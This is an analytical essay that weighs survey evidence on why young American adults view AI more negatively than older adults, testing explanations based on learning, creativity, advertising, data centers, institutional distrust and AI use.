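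Academica's *Inside Higher Ed survey outlines student opinions on AI* reports that 97% of the students in that survey wanted colleges to respond to AI-assisted cheating, for example with clearer policies or oral exams. But 55% said AI had both helped and hindered their critical thinking. People with that view could easily choose "equal amounts of harm and good" on Gallup's harm question.

### Whether the young are more worried than other people

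Worry about learning could explain the youth gap only if young adults were more worried than older people, or if the worry affected their view of AI more strongly. The 2025 round of the Bentley-Gallup survey offers evidence that young adults are not more worried. It found that 56% of them were concerned about AI helping students with homework or studying, compared with 65% to 78% of the older age groups, even though young adults were already the most negative about AI overall (Bentley-Gallup, 2025).

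Under the cautious assumptions used earlier, the margin of error for a comparison between two age groups is about 10 points. Young adults were clearly less worried than the most worried older group, but the gap between them and the least worried older group could be sampling error. The figures contain no evidence that young adults were more worried than older adults.

The learning argument may still hold, because "helping" with homework might mean explaining a hard idea, which young people may know from experience can be useful. When Quinnipiac asked in April 2026 whether AI helped students learn or helped them avoid learning, younger adults were much more likely than the oldest to say it helped them avoid learning. Perhaps young people object to AI that replaces study but not to AI that supports it, a distinction the trials partly support. But the two polls were a year apart and used different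 age groups, so this reading is only a possibility.

The March Quinnipiac University Poll asked more simply whether AI would do more harm or more good in education. The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no opinion.

| Generation | More harm in education | More harm, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z adults | 68% | 70% |
| Millennials | 66% | 71% |
| Generation X | 67% | 72% |
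| Baby boomers | 60% | 67% |
| Silent Generation (born 1928–1945) | 47% | 66% |

Among people with an opinion, the generations hardly differ. The share of the whole public expecting more harm in education also rose, from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Concern about schools could therefore have helped turn Americans of all ages against AI in the latest year, but it would not explain a gap between young and old.

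Adults worry about their own thinking too. Elon University surveyed US adults in the week after Gallup finished the Bentley-Gallup interviews. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39% of people who used chatbots and similar tools felt they were growing too dependent on them for answers. Among all adults, 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were confident.

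Comparisons within Gen Z also weaken the argument. School students use AI more than Gen Z adults do (56% use it at least weekly, compared with 48%), and they are the ones who encounter it in class. Yet they are nine percentage points less likely to expect it to make learning harder. With a design effect of about 2, the margin of error for that difference is around 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gen Z adults may have a clearer idea of what students stand to lose, because more of them finished school without AI. Or they may think, as older people often do, that the students who came after them have it too easy.

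Some young adults had little chance to use AI as students. People aged 26 to 29 in May 2026, who make up about a third of Gallup's youngest age band, were at least 22 when ChatGPT came out. Most of those who went to college at the usual age had finished or nearly finished a bachelor's degree by then. Hrynowski has said that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest about AI, whereas one would expect them to be the least angry if the anger came mainly from the classroom.

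The recent fall in young people's confidence is also too small to explain much of the latest change. If the share who think AI speeds up learning also fell by seven points among young adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey, and everyone behind that drop switched to "more harm", they would account for only about two-thirds of the 11-point rise. It is very unlikely that all of them switched. People who already had doubts about AI and learning could have become more worried without changing their answer, but there is little sign of that, because the figure for critical thinking held steady.

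In the more plausible version of the argument, young and old worry about learning to a similar degree, but the young give it more weight because their own skills are at stake. That could have helped open the gap by 2025, before young people's expectations about jobs turned sharply worse. Gallup could test this by asking the same people the harm question and whether they think AI is weakening their own abilities, then comparing how strongly the answers correlate at different ages.

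## Creativity, human contact and the environment

Young people's fears about jobs and learning mostly concern what they themselves could lose. They may also dislike AI for what it does to other things they value, such as art, friendship and the natural world. For example, someone who doesn't plan to become an illustrator can still hate the idea of software replacing illustrators.

*Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Stewart and Tanner, 2026), lists creativity, human relationships and the environment among Gen Z's concerns about AI, alongside jobs and thinking skills. If the first three explain why young Americans view AI more negatively than older Americans do, the two groups should differ more on these subjects than on AI in general.

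### Advertisements made with AI

In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, 79% of adults said they had seen an advertisement in the past 30 days that looked as if a business had made it with AI. Asked how they felt about businesses using AI to create ads, 49% were negative, 19% positive and 32% neutral.

Among young adults, 66% were negative. The share was 51% in the 30-to-44 age band, 38% in the 45-to-59 band and 46% in the oldest band. The estimated youth gap is 21 points, about twice the 10-point gap on the harm question.

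The middle answers may explain part of the difference. On the harm question, 52% of adults chose "equal amounts", whereas only 32% were neutral about ads, so the age groups had more room to diverge on ads. Each gap has a margin of error of around 8 points, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the same people answered both questions and an unusual sample would tend to push both gaps in the same direction.

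Gallup also asked which uses of AI in advertising were acceptable if businesses disclosed them. Three-quarters of adults accepted AI for brainstorming and early drafts, and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or videos. But 62% said creating people or voices with AI was unacceptable. Among young adults, 73% said so, by far the highest share of any age group.

Noah Giansiracusa, the Bentley mathematician, thinks people want advertising to be authentic communication between humans. On Bentley University's page about the survey, he accepts that people often find ads annoying but argues that ads are still an important way for a company to talk to its customers. The public was more tolerant of AI as a brainstorming aid than as a substitute for a human face, which fits his view. Most people rejected artificial people and voices even when their use was disclosed, so fear of being tricked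 can't be the only objection. Some respondents may have been thinking of the actors who would lose work.

Giansiracusa's comment is about people of all ages, so it explains the youth gap only if young adults want human contact in advertising more than older people do. If that were the main reason for the gap, the age groups should differ most over artificial people and voices, but the estimated gap on that question is 14 points, compared with 21 points for AI ads in general. Young adults were also less accepting than older people of every other use, including brainstorming, which doesn't involve showing customers an artificial person.

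Another survey gives Giansiracusa's reading some support. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, and the research firm Sonata Insights surveyed 505 US consumers aged 16 to 43. EMARKETER's *AI ads win over millennials, but Gen Z still isn't convinced* (2026) reports that 39% of Gen Z respondents felt negative about AI ads, compared with 20% of millennials. PPC Land's *IAB introduces disclosure framework as Gen Z trust in AI ads plummets* reports that most Gen Z respondents described brands that use AI as inauthentic, disconnected or unethical. "Inauthentic" and "disconnected" are consistent with a wish for human contact, but "unethical" could refer to many other complaints.

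### Creativity

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, a month after that year's Bentley-Gallup interviews. Of those under 30, 61% said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively. Stewart and Tanner put this about 20 points above the share among people aged 65 and over.

In May, 36% of young adults had told Gallup that AI did more harm than good. In the other sample, 61% expected AI to damage creativity. If the two samples were similar, at least a quarter of young adults expected this damage but did not think AI did more harm than good overall.

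In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked adults how chatbots affected their own creativity. Among all adults under 30, 20% said chatbots hurt it and 25% said they helped (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only 2% of people aged 65 and over reported harm, but 77% of them did not use chatbots. The table leaves out non-users.

| Age | Use chatbots | Chatbots hurt their creativity (users only) | Chatbots help their creativity (users only) |
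|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 30% | 38% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 23% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 17% | 48% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 9% | 43% |

Among chatbot users, young people are about three times as likely as the oldest to say that chatbots hurt their creativity, so differences in who uses chatbots don't fully explain the age gap. Still, more young users say chatbots help their creativity than say they hurt it. The complaints are also about users' own creativity, which makes them closer to a fear of losing skills than to a concern for art or artists.

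In Gallup's Gen Z study, 38% of 14- to 29-year-olds expected AI to hurt their ability to come up with new ideas. Gallup's *How American Youth View AI* had reported 36% a year earlier, a difference small enough to be chance, even though many young people became angrier about AI during that year. The share who expected AI to help fell from 42% to less than 38%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked more directly about art in February and March 2026. It found that 53% of young adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the creative arts, compared with 32% of people aged 65 and over. People aged 30 to 49 were nearly as negative, at 50%, so the age divide is clearer at around 50 than at 30.

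### Human contact

In Pew's June 2025 survey, 58% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, about 20 points more than among those 65 and over.

In February 2026, only 7% of all adults told Pew Research Center that chatbots hurt their relationships, and 6% said chatbots helped, with little difference by age. Young adults thus seem to worry more about other people's relationships, or about the future, than about their own relationships now. This is consistent with the idea that they object on principle, and also with a common tendency to think other people are more easily harmed than oneself.

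The worry is widespread among older people too. Rainie and Anderson report that 69% of adults in Elon University's May 2026 survey said AI would weaken bonds between people. In the same survey, 64% thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, rather than free them to find greater purpose. Majorities this large must include many people over 30, who make up about four-fifths of adults.

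### Data centers and the environment

Besides fears about jobs, Marco Marabelli of Bentley points to young people's greater concern for the environment, because AI's data centers use a lot of electricity and water and contribute to global warming. This would explain why young adults view AI more negatively than older people do only if they are more likely to see AI as bad for the environment and that belief lowers their overall opinion of it.

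Polls support the first condition, but more strongly on some questions than on others. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) uses a January survey of 8,512 adults. In March, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,000 adults for its annual environment poll. Gallup's youngest group was aged 18 to 34, so the last column compares it with people aged 35 and over.

| Survey in 2026 | Answer | Youngest group | Older adults (estimate) | Gap (estimate) |
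|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the environment will be negative | 67% | 43% | +24 points |
| Pew Research Center, January | Data centers are mostly bad for the environment | 54% | 35% | +19 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Oppose new data centers in their area | 70% | 58% | +12 points |
| Gallup, March | Worry "a great deal" about AI data centers' environmental impact | 52% | 45% | +7 points |
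| Gallup, March | Oppose an AI data center in their area | 74% | 71% | +3 points |
| Gallup, March | Worry at least "a fair amount" about AI data centers' environmental impact | 71% | 70% | +1 point |

Gallup's wider age band explains only a few points of the difference between its results and Pew's. A better explanation is that many older people have no settled view of AI's environmental effects but say they are worried when an interviewer asks. In Annenberg's summer survey, 23% of people aged 65 and over were not sure how AI would affect the environment, compared with 5% of young adults. When people who were not sure are excluded, the gap between young and older people falls from 24 points to about 18.

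Young adults therefore stand out for believing that AI harms the environment, but much less for how worried they are. Opposition to local data centers is also high at every age. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found no meaningful age difference, and TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) describes opposition in later polls as cutting across age groups.

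Some people oppose data centers for reasons other than the environment. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave opponents a list of possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, half mentioned the centers' use of resources, but others mentioned traffic, utility bills or AI itself.

Few people mention the environment unprompted when discussing AI's future. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports on a February survey in which 1,741 voters were asked to describe in their own words how they expected AI to change things over five years. About one in five of those who answered raised job losses or related economic fears, while only dozens mentioned water, energy or data centers. Those who mentioned these environmental issues were disproportionately younger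 women, which gives Marabelli some support, but they were too few to explain a generation's opinions.

The timing also fits poorly with the environmental argument. Young people cared about the environment before 2024, yet in 2023 they were less negative about AI than older people. News about data centers could have led them to connect the two issues later. In Pew's survey, 48% of people who had heard a little about data centers called them mostly bad for the environment, compared with 63% of people who had heard a lot. But Pew and Gallup first asked about data centers in 2026, so their polls cannot show whether young people's views of data centers worsened along with their views of AI.

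### Whether a general dislike colors the answers

People who already dislike AI may answer almost any question about it negatively, which psychologists call a halo effect. If so, young adults criticize AI's effect on art or the climate partly because they already dislike AI.

Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life. A general dislike of AI should produce a gap of roughly the same size in each, while particular concerns should make some gaps much wider. The last column leaves out people who were not sure.

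| Area | Young adults expecting a negative impact | Aged 30 and over (estimate) | Youth gap (estimate) | Youth gap among those with a view (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 67% | 43% | +24 | +18 |
| Household utility costs | 53% | 34% | +19 | +24 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 63% | 49% | +14 | +12 |
| Employment and jobs | 69% | 55% | +14 | +13 |
| Education and skills | 51% | 37% | +14 | +14 |
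| Creative arts | 53% | 41% | +12 | +17 |
| Medical research | 25% | 14% | +11 | +14 |
| The economy | 45% | 36% | +9 | +10 |
| Mental health | 53% | 46% | +7 | +8 |
| Government services | 36% | 29% | +7 | +5 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 60% | +6 | +6 |
| Privacy and data security | 72% | 68% | +4 | +1 |
| US competition with China | 45% | 42% | +3 | +8 |

The results suggest that both play a part. The gap averages about 11 points, close to the gap on AI's overall impact, and it appears even in medical research, where concern for art or nature would not apply. But the gaps vary widely, and the widest in both columns are for the environment and utility costs, the two subjects most closely tied to data centers. The gap for creative arts is about average among all respondents but third widest among people with a view. With just over 200 young adults in each survey, each gap has a margin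 of error of around 9 points, so only the widest and narrowest gaps clearly differ.

The wide gap on utility costs also suggests that young people's objections may not rest on principle alone. A higher electricity bill leaves them with less money, which can hurt more on a starting salary.

Party affiliation explains little of the age difference. Democrats are more negative than Republicans by 23 points about AI ads and by 19 points about data centers' effect on the environment. Even if young adults were 15 points more likely than older people to be Democrats and 15 points less likely to be Republicans, that would add only about 3 points to the age gap on either question.

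A halo effect could also help explain why the public as a whole is so concerned about AI's environmental impact. In a 2025 poll with AP-NORC, the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (2025) found that 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about it, compared with 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. Livestock farming produces far more greenhouse gas than AI does. Heavy news coverage of data centers may be part of the reason, and so may a dislike of AI that has little to do with the climate.

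Social pressure could strengthen the halo among the young. Stewart and Tanner describe a growing stigma, with some members of Gen Z calling AI-generated content "fake and deeply uncool" and one student saying that a person's use of AI is a "red flag". Where friends talk like this, disliking AI may be partly a way to fit in. But Project Liberty's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* describes in-depth interviews in which 18- to 29-year-olds weighed AI's benefits and drawbacks separately for different settings, which they would have had no reason to do if they simply rejected the technology.

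The environment could still explain a good part of the youth gap. In Gallup's 2024 survey, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were about 21 points more likely than others to say AI does more harm than good. If expecting environmental harm made the same difference, Annenberg's 24-point gap on the environment would explain about 5 points (24% of 21), or half, of the youth gap. This estimate is probably too high, because some people expect environmental harm only because they already dislike AI.

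Changes in opinion around the time of the Bentley-Gallup interviews also suggest a weaker link, because many people turned against having a data center nearby without becoming more negative about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer surveys, and from 58% to 70% among young adults. Over the same period, the share of young adults who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country did not rise, and may have fallen. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change of sample does not explain these results.

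## The explanation from distrust of business and institutions

Young adults may object to the people who control AI as much as they fear its effects on jobs, learning, art and the environment. Companies build most AI systems and decide how to use them, so someone who expects companies to put profit first has reason to expect harm from AI, however well it works. If young adults distrust companies and other institutions more than older people do, they may be extending that distrust to AI.

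Stewart and Tanner argue that Gen Z sees AI adding to the success of a technology sector dominated by a few companies while everyone else bears the burden. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, from August 2026, describes a survey in which young people were suspicious of leading figures in AI as well as of the technology.

### Young adults' views of business

Before their views of AI worsened sharply, young adults already thought less of business than older adults did. In the 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey, 56% of young adults said businesses had a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 68% of people over 45. 19% thought businesses were good for the environment, compared with 30% of people aged 60 and over. On both questions, young adults were about 11 points less favorable than the estimate for everyone aged 30 and over.

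Yet in the same survey, young adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly about as much as other people did. They became more distrustful than others only in 2026, when their trust fell by 10 points. Their lower opinion of business was therefore not enough by itself to make them distrust how businesses use AI, though it may have made them quicker to lose trust once something went wrong.

Americans as a whole also viewed business less favorably in 2026. The share who saw its impact on people's lives as positive fell from 65% to 61%, according to Gallup's *Bentley University* page, after rising every year from 55% in 2022. Trust in businesses to act in society's best interest fell from 43% to 41%. Bentley University reports that distrust of the federal government rose from 69% to 74%.

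### Which institutions young people distrust

Gallup also asks Americans every June how much confidence they have in 17 institutions. For *June Wave 1* (2026), it interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone from 1 to 15 June, about a month after the Bentley-Gallup survey. The table shows the share of each age group with "very little" confidence in 13 of the institutions.

| Institution | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | Youngest minus oldest |
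|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 56% | 41% | 27% | +29 points |
| Big business | 62% | 46% | 37% | +25 points |
| The presidency | 66% | 53% | 41% | +25 points |
| Television news | 64% | 54% | 41% | +23 points |
| The military | 29% | 15% | 7% | +22 points |
| The police | 30% | 24% | 10% | +20 points |
| The medical system | 40% | 33% | 23% | +17 points |
| Banks | 30% | 32% | 16% | +14 points |
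| Congress | 57% | 49% | 51% | +6 points |
| Small business | 8% | 4% | 5% | +3 points |
| Public schools | 33% | 37% | 32% | +1 point |
| Organized labor | 19% | 19% | 24% | −5 points |
| Higher education | 19% | 26% | 25% | −6 points |

If Gallup reached about 200 people aged 18 to 34, the gaps in the last column have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the widest gaps are real but the exact order of institutions is uncertain.

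Young people are more distrustful overall, with the youngest group on average 12 points more likely than the oldest to have very little confidence across all 17 institutions. But they think no worse of universities, schools or unions than older people do, and very few of them distrust small businesses. They most distrust large companies and the presidency. The age gap is widest for technology companies, which is consistent with distrust of business contributing to young people's negative views of AI.

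Comparing institutions also tests this explanation. If people judge AI by the institution that uses it, young and old should differ most about AI where they differ most about the institution. The military fits this pattern, since young people have less confidence in it and Quinnipiac found Gen Z much more opposed to its use of AI for surveillance. Education doesn't fit, because young people trust schools and universities as much as older people do, yet in Annenberg's summer survey they were 14 points more likely to expect AI to harm education.

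Someone who blames technology companies could reply that schools only buy AI and that companies such as OpenAI make it. Young adults' negative views would then come from distrust of one industry, which is a narrower claim than distrust of institutions in general.

They also still seem to look to government to restrain that industry. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 74% of young adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 68% of all adults. Many young adults must therefore want more regulation from a government they don't much trust. The six-point difference could be chance, so wanting more regulation does not clearly set the young apart.

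### The August 2026 youth poll

A poll by the news site Axios and the polling company Generation Lab found that young people were unhappy about many things besides AI. The poll surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 from 29 July to 4 August (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). Of these, 244 had no education beyond high school, 457 had some college or an associate degree, and 374 had at least a bachelor's degree.

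Axios calls the sample representative but does not explain how Generation Lab recruited it. The stated margin of error, 3.01 points, is almost exactly that of a simple random sample of the same size, so it probably does not account for weighting. With a design effect of 2, the margin would be a little over 4 points.

Two-thirds of respondents disapproved of President Trump's performance, and 48% called the national economy poor. When asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, 26% the Democrats and 22% the Republicans. 47% had a positive or neutral view of capitalism, compared with 68% for socialism. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, doubts that respondents were thinking about economic theory and suggests that socialism may appeal to them as a way to shake up the status quo.

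Beschloss applies similar reasoning to AI, telling Axios that young people are "kind of thumbs-down on everything" and that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause".

The results on job losses give this explanation some support. In the survey, 3% of respondents, or about 32 people, said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI. Another 24% said they knew someone who had, and 61% said they knew nobody who had. As Talev notes, research suggests that fewer people have lost jobs to AI than such answers imply. Someone who already thinks badly of employers may find it easy to believe that an employer replaced a worker with AI.

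But the poll includes no one over 34, so it can't show that young people are unusually distrustful. Older Americans also have little confidence in institutions. In Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026), an average of 27% of all adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the 14 institutions tracked since 1993.

Respondents also did not view AI negatively on every question. For example, 71% said they were as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, or more so. That figure includes people who were uneasy then and are equally uneasy now, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that young people are blaming AI for everything that has gone wrong.

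### Party, gender and education

Young adults' distrust could also reflect their politics. Democrats tend to be warier of AI than Republicans, and with a Republican in the White House they have much less confidence in most institutions. If young adults are more often Democrats, party differences could explain an apparent age gap.

Republicans are the political group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who do fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop in any group, according to Gallup. So opposition to the president doesn't fully explain why views of AI have recently become less favorable.

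A rough calculation shows how much of young adults' negativity their party loyalties could explain. In the Axios poll, 37% of respondents were Democrats, 29% independents and 26% Republicans. The column headed "Young people, predicted from party" shows how many young people would give the negative answer if those in each group had the same views as that group's members of all ages. It leaves out the 8% of respondents who fit none of the three groups.

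| Negative answer in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Young people, predicted from party | Young people, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg, February–March) | 45% | 42% | 38% | 42% | 53% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg, June–July) | 41% | 46% | 36% | 41% | 47% |
| Negative view of ads made with AI (Gallup, May) | 59% | 49% | 36% | 49% | 66% |
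| Very little confidence in large technology companies (Gallup, June) | 50% | 41% | 23% | 40% | 56% |

The actual figures are for 18- to 29-year-olds, except in the last row, which covers people aged 18 to 34. The predictions are all within about two points of the national figures, so party explains very little of the youth gap.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on the Axios sample. In every row, young people were more negative than the most negative political group, although only by a point in the summer, so no mixture of average Democrats, independents and Republicans could produce their figures. At least some young people must be more negative than older people with the same politics.

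An NBC News poll from early 2026 shows the same pattern. Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* reports that 20% of Democrats viewed AI positively and 56% negatively, a difference of −36 points. For voters aged 18 to 34, the difference was −44 points. Young voters were therefore more negative than they would have been if they had all been Democrats with typical Democratic views.

These results don't show which young people account for the youth gap. It might be equally wide in both parties, or it might come almost entirely from young Democrats.

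Differences in the share of women cannot explain the age gap, because women make up about half of every age group. Their share is slightly larger among older Americans because women live longer, and since women are warier of AI, this should make older people look a little more negative. But young women might account for much of the young adults' figure. In the NBC poll, women aged 18 to 49 were at −41, while men over 50 were at +2. Ranked Brief gives no comparable figures for younger men or older women, so it is unclear how much of that difference comes from age and how much from gender.

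Education doesn't explain young people's distrust of technology companies either. In Gallup's June poll, 40% of college graduates had very little confidence in these companies, as did 41% of people with some college and 38% of people with a high school education or less. Young people's wider discontent also extends beyond college students. In November 2025, Axios and Generation Lab found that 40% of college students had a positive or neutral view of capitalism, not far from the 47% among all 18- to 34-year-olds the following summer.

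Income might matter more. Upper-income voters were at +2 in the NBC poll, and most people in their twenties earn less than they will later. But distrust of technology companies was, if anything, slightly less common among people with household incomes under $50,000 (37%) than among those with $100,000 or more (42%). Low income might therefore make young adults more negative about AI, but not by making them distrust technology companies more.

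### Whether views of business and AI moved together

If general distrust fully explained why young adults' opinion of AI has worsened, their opinion of business should have worsened about as much. Gallup's *How Do Americans Feel About Business?* provides the 2025 figures on confidence in big business.

| Measure | Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | Young adults | 36% | 47% | +11 points |
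| Confidence in big business | Aged 18–34 | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| AI does more harm than good | All adults | 31% | 39% | +8 points |
| Businesses have a positive impact on people's lives | All adults | 65% | 61% | −4 points |
| Confidence in big business | All adults | 15% | 17% | +2 points |
| Very little or no confidence in large technology companies | All adults | 32% | 41% | +9 points |

The share of young people confident in big business did not fall, while the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose by 11 points. With about 200 young respondents in each June poll, the margin of error for the change in confidence is around 8 points, so a modest fall is possible. The share also had little room to fall, since only 10% were confident to begin with, and it would not change if a young person went from "some" confidence to "very little".

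Positive answers to the Bentley-Gallup question on people's lives had more room to fall, but the national result is consistent with several possibilities. If the share of young adults who saw business as a positive force had dropped by 11 points, from 56% to 45%, that would account for only about 2 of the 4 points by which the national figure fell, and a small decline among older people would account for the rest. The share could equally have fallen by 4 points among both young adults and older people.

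The argument fits the year before less well. Between 2024 and 2025, Americans' views of business improved slightly, while the share of young adults who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 27% to 36%. General confidence in institutions was also too steady to explain much. In Gallup's June polls, average confidence in the 14 long-tracked institutions was 28% in 2024 and 27% in 2026, while the "more harm" share among young adults rose by 20 points.

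Distrust of technology companies fits the latest year's change much better. The share of adults with very little or no confidence in them rose by 9 points, close to the 8-point rise in "more harm" answers. Gallup found no comparable rise in distrust of any other institution in 2026. But technology companies spent that year promoting AI, so dislike of AI may have helped cause distrust of the companies, rather than the reverse.

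Distrust probably matters about as much as job fears. In 2024, 31% of all adults saw more harm than good in AI, and 55% of that group did not trust businesses at all to use it responsibly, so about 17% of adults held both views. According to Gallup, 33% of all adults did not trust businesses at all on AI that year. About 52% of these distrustful adults therefore saw more harm than good (17 divided by 33), compared with about 21% of everyone else.

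The difference is 31 points. The share of young adults with no trust at all rose by 12 points in the latest year. If losing all trust made each person who lost it 31 points more likely to answer "more harm", that would account for about 4 points of the 11-point rise. Adding this to the 3 points estimated for job fears would count some people twice, because many of those who lost trust probably also began to expect job losses. The 4-point estimate may also be too high, because disliking AI can cause distrust.

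Researchers can't tell from the published percentages how much of the youth gap comes from distrust. They would need each respondent's answers to compare young and old people who have the same party, gender, education and trust in business. Distrust could explain the gap if it disappeared in that comparison, but if most of it remained, young adults would have to be reacting to something else. Researchers would still need to interview the same people repeatedly to find out whether they lost trust in companies before or after they turned against AI.

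## Whether using AI makes young people like it less

Young adults may also be reacting to AI itself. They are among its heaviest users and are the most negative age group on most broad questions about it. Some commentators have connected the two. Abrams (2026), in *The kids are right about AI*, calls the link "a noteworthy correlation". Fortune (2026) reported in April that the more young people engage with AI, the worse they feel about it.

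Using AI could make young people like it less if experience reveals its faults. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will see it make things up, and may notice that writing without it has become harder. But experience could also build comfort, because a technology that sounds sinister in the news may prove useful for rewriting an email. Bentley faculty took this view in 2025, when trust in businesses' use of AI was rising. Mareike Möhlmann, a professor of computer information systems, told Bentley University that "increased exposure and use seem to be fostering greater trust". Noah Giansiracusa also listed firsthand experience among the likely reasons for the rise.

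### AI use by age

The table's first three columns of figures come from Pew's surveys, as reported by McClain. The last column comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey and shows the share of people who had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month.

| Age | Ever use chatbots, 2024 | Ever use chatbots, 2026 | Use chatbots daily, 2026 | Heavy AI users, June–July 2026 |
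|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 37% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 46% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 29% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 21% |

Young adults are the most likely to have ever used a chatbot, but people aged 30 to 49 use AI at least as heavily. If heavy use turned people against AI, the two groups should be about equally negative. But in Pew's February survey, young adults were 9 percentage points more likely than people aged 30 to 49 to expect AI to harm society.

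The two groups also use chatbots for much the same things. Just over half of each group use them to search for information, about a third use them to create or edit images or videos, and about four in ten workers use them on the job. The clearest difference is that 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of people aged 30 to 49. So there is little sign that young adults dislike AI because they use it for different purposes, although using it at work may feel different to a trainee than to a manager.

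Concern also didn't grow most in the age groups where chatbot use grew most. Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use rose by 20 points among people aged 30 to 49, 17 points among those aged 50 to 64, and 11 points among young adults. Over nearly the same period, concern about AI in Pew's surveys rose much more among young adults than among people aged 30 to 49, and fell among those aged 50 to 64.

### Feelings about AI among heavy users and non-users

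The members of Gen Z who use AI most often also like it best. In its early-2026 study of 14- to 29-year-olds, Gallup compared daily users with people who never use AI.

| AI makes them feel | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. They also contradict Fortune's claim that young people feel worse the more they engage with AI, even though Fortune's article cites the same study's finding that excitement fell.

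Among adults of all ages, people who use AI more are also less negative about it. In a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults, reported in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 31% of daily users thought AI would make society worse over 20 years, compared with 65% of people who never used it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

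Young people use AI more than older people and are also more negative about it, so it is easy to conclude, wrongly, that people who use AI more like it less. The headline of Sheera (2026), *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals*, describes individual users, but the Pew findings the article discusses compare age groups.

### How a group can use AI more and dislike it more

Imagine 100 young people and 100 older people.

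| Group | Users | Users who dislike AI | Non-users | Non-users who dislike AI | Total who dislike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 18 (90%) | 50 |
| Older | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50 | 25 (50%) | 35 |

Young Americans are more likely than older Americans to use AI (80% compared with 50%) and to dislike it (50% compared with 35%). Yet in both age groups, users are much less likely than non-users to dislike it. Young people are more negative overall because, among both users and non-users, they are more negative than older people.

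In this example, young people's heavier use of AI makes the age gap look smaller. If only 50 of the young people used AI, and the other 50 felt as today's young non-users do, 65 of the 100 would dislike it instead of 50.

Annenberg's summer figures allow a similar calculation with real data. The middle column below shows how negative each age group would be if its heavy users, light users and non-users had the same views as their counterparts of all ages.

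| Age | Negative about AI's impact on the US, predicted from use | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 38% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 37% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 40% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 42% | 30% |

The oldest group is the least negative about AI, although it has the most non-users and would be the most negative if views depended only on how much people use AI. Young adults are 9 points more negative than their use predicts, which is about the margin of error for their age group. In the spring survey, the difference was 12 points. Something other than how much they use AI must explain why young adults are more negative than older people.

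### Falling excitement among daily users

Daily users were happier about AI than non-users, but they still became less enthusiastic. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of daily users in Gallup's Gen Z study who felt excited fell by 18 points to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points to 38%. The study included about 350 daily users in 2026. If it included a similar number in 2025, the margin of error for these changes is around 10 points, so the fall in excitement is more certain than the fall in hope.

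Overall use barely changed, so young people did not sour on AI because large numbers of them gave it up.

Anger followed a different pattern, rising by 9 points across Gen Z but not changing significantly among daily users, who made up 22% of the 2026 sample. If their anger stayed the same, anger among everyone else must have risen by about 12 points (9 divided by 0.78). So most of the new anger came from people who use AI less often or never. This is hard to explain if young people become angry mainly by discovering AI's faults through constant use.

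Total use can stay flat while some people start using AI and others stop. Some of the daily users in 2026 may have been new and reluctant, for example because an employer expected them to use AI. Kotaku describes young people who keep using it because they feel they have no choice. If reluctant users replaced enthusiasts, daily users as a group would become less excited even if nobody changed their mind. But movement between groups can't change the level of excitement across Gen Z as a whole, which fell by 14 points, so many young people must have become less excited.

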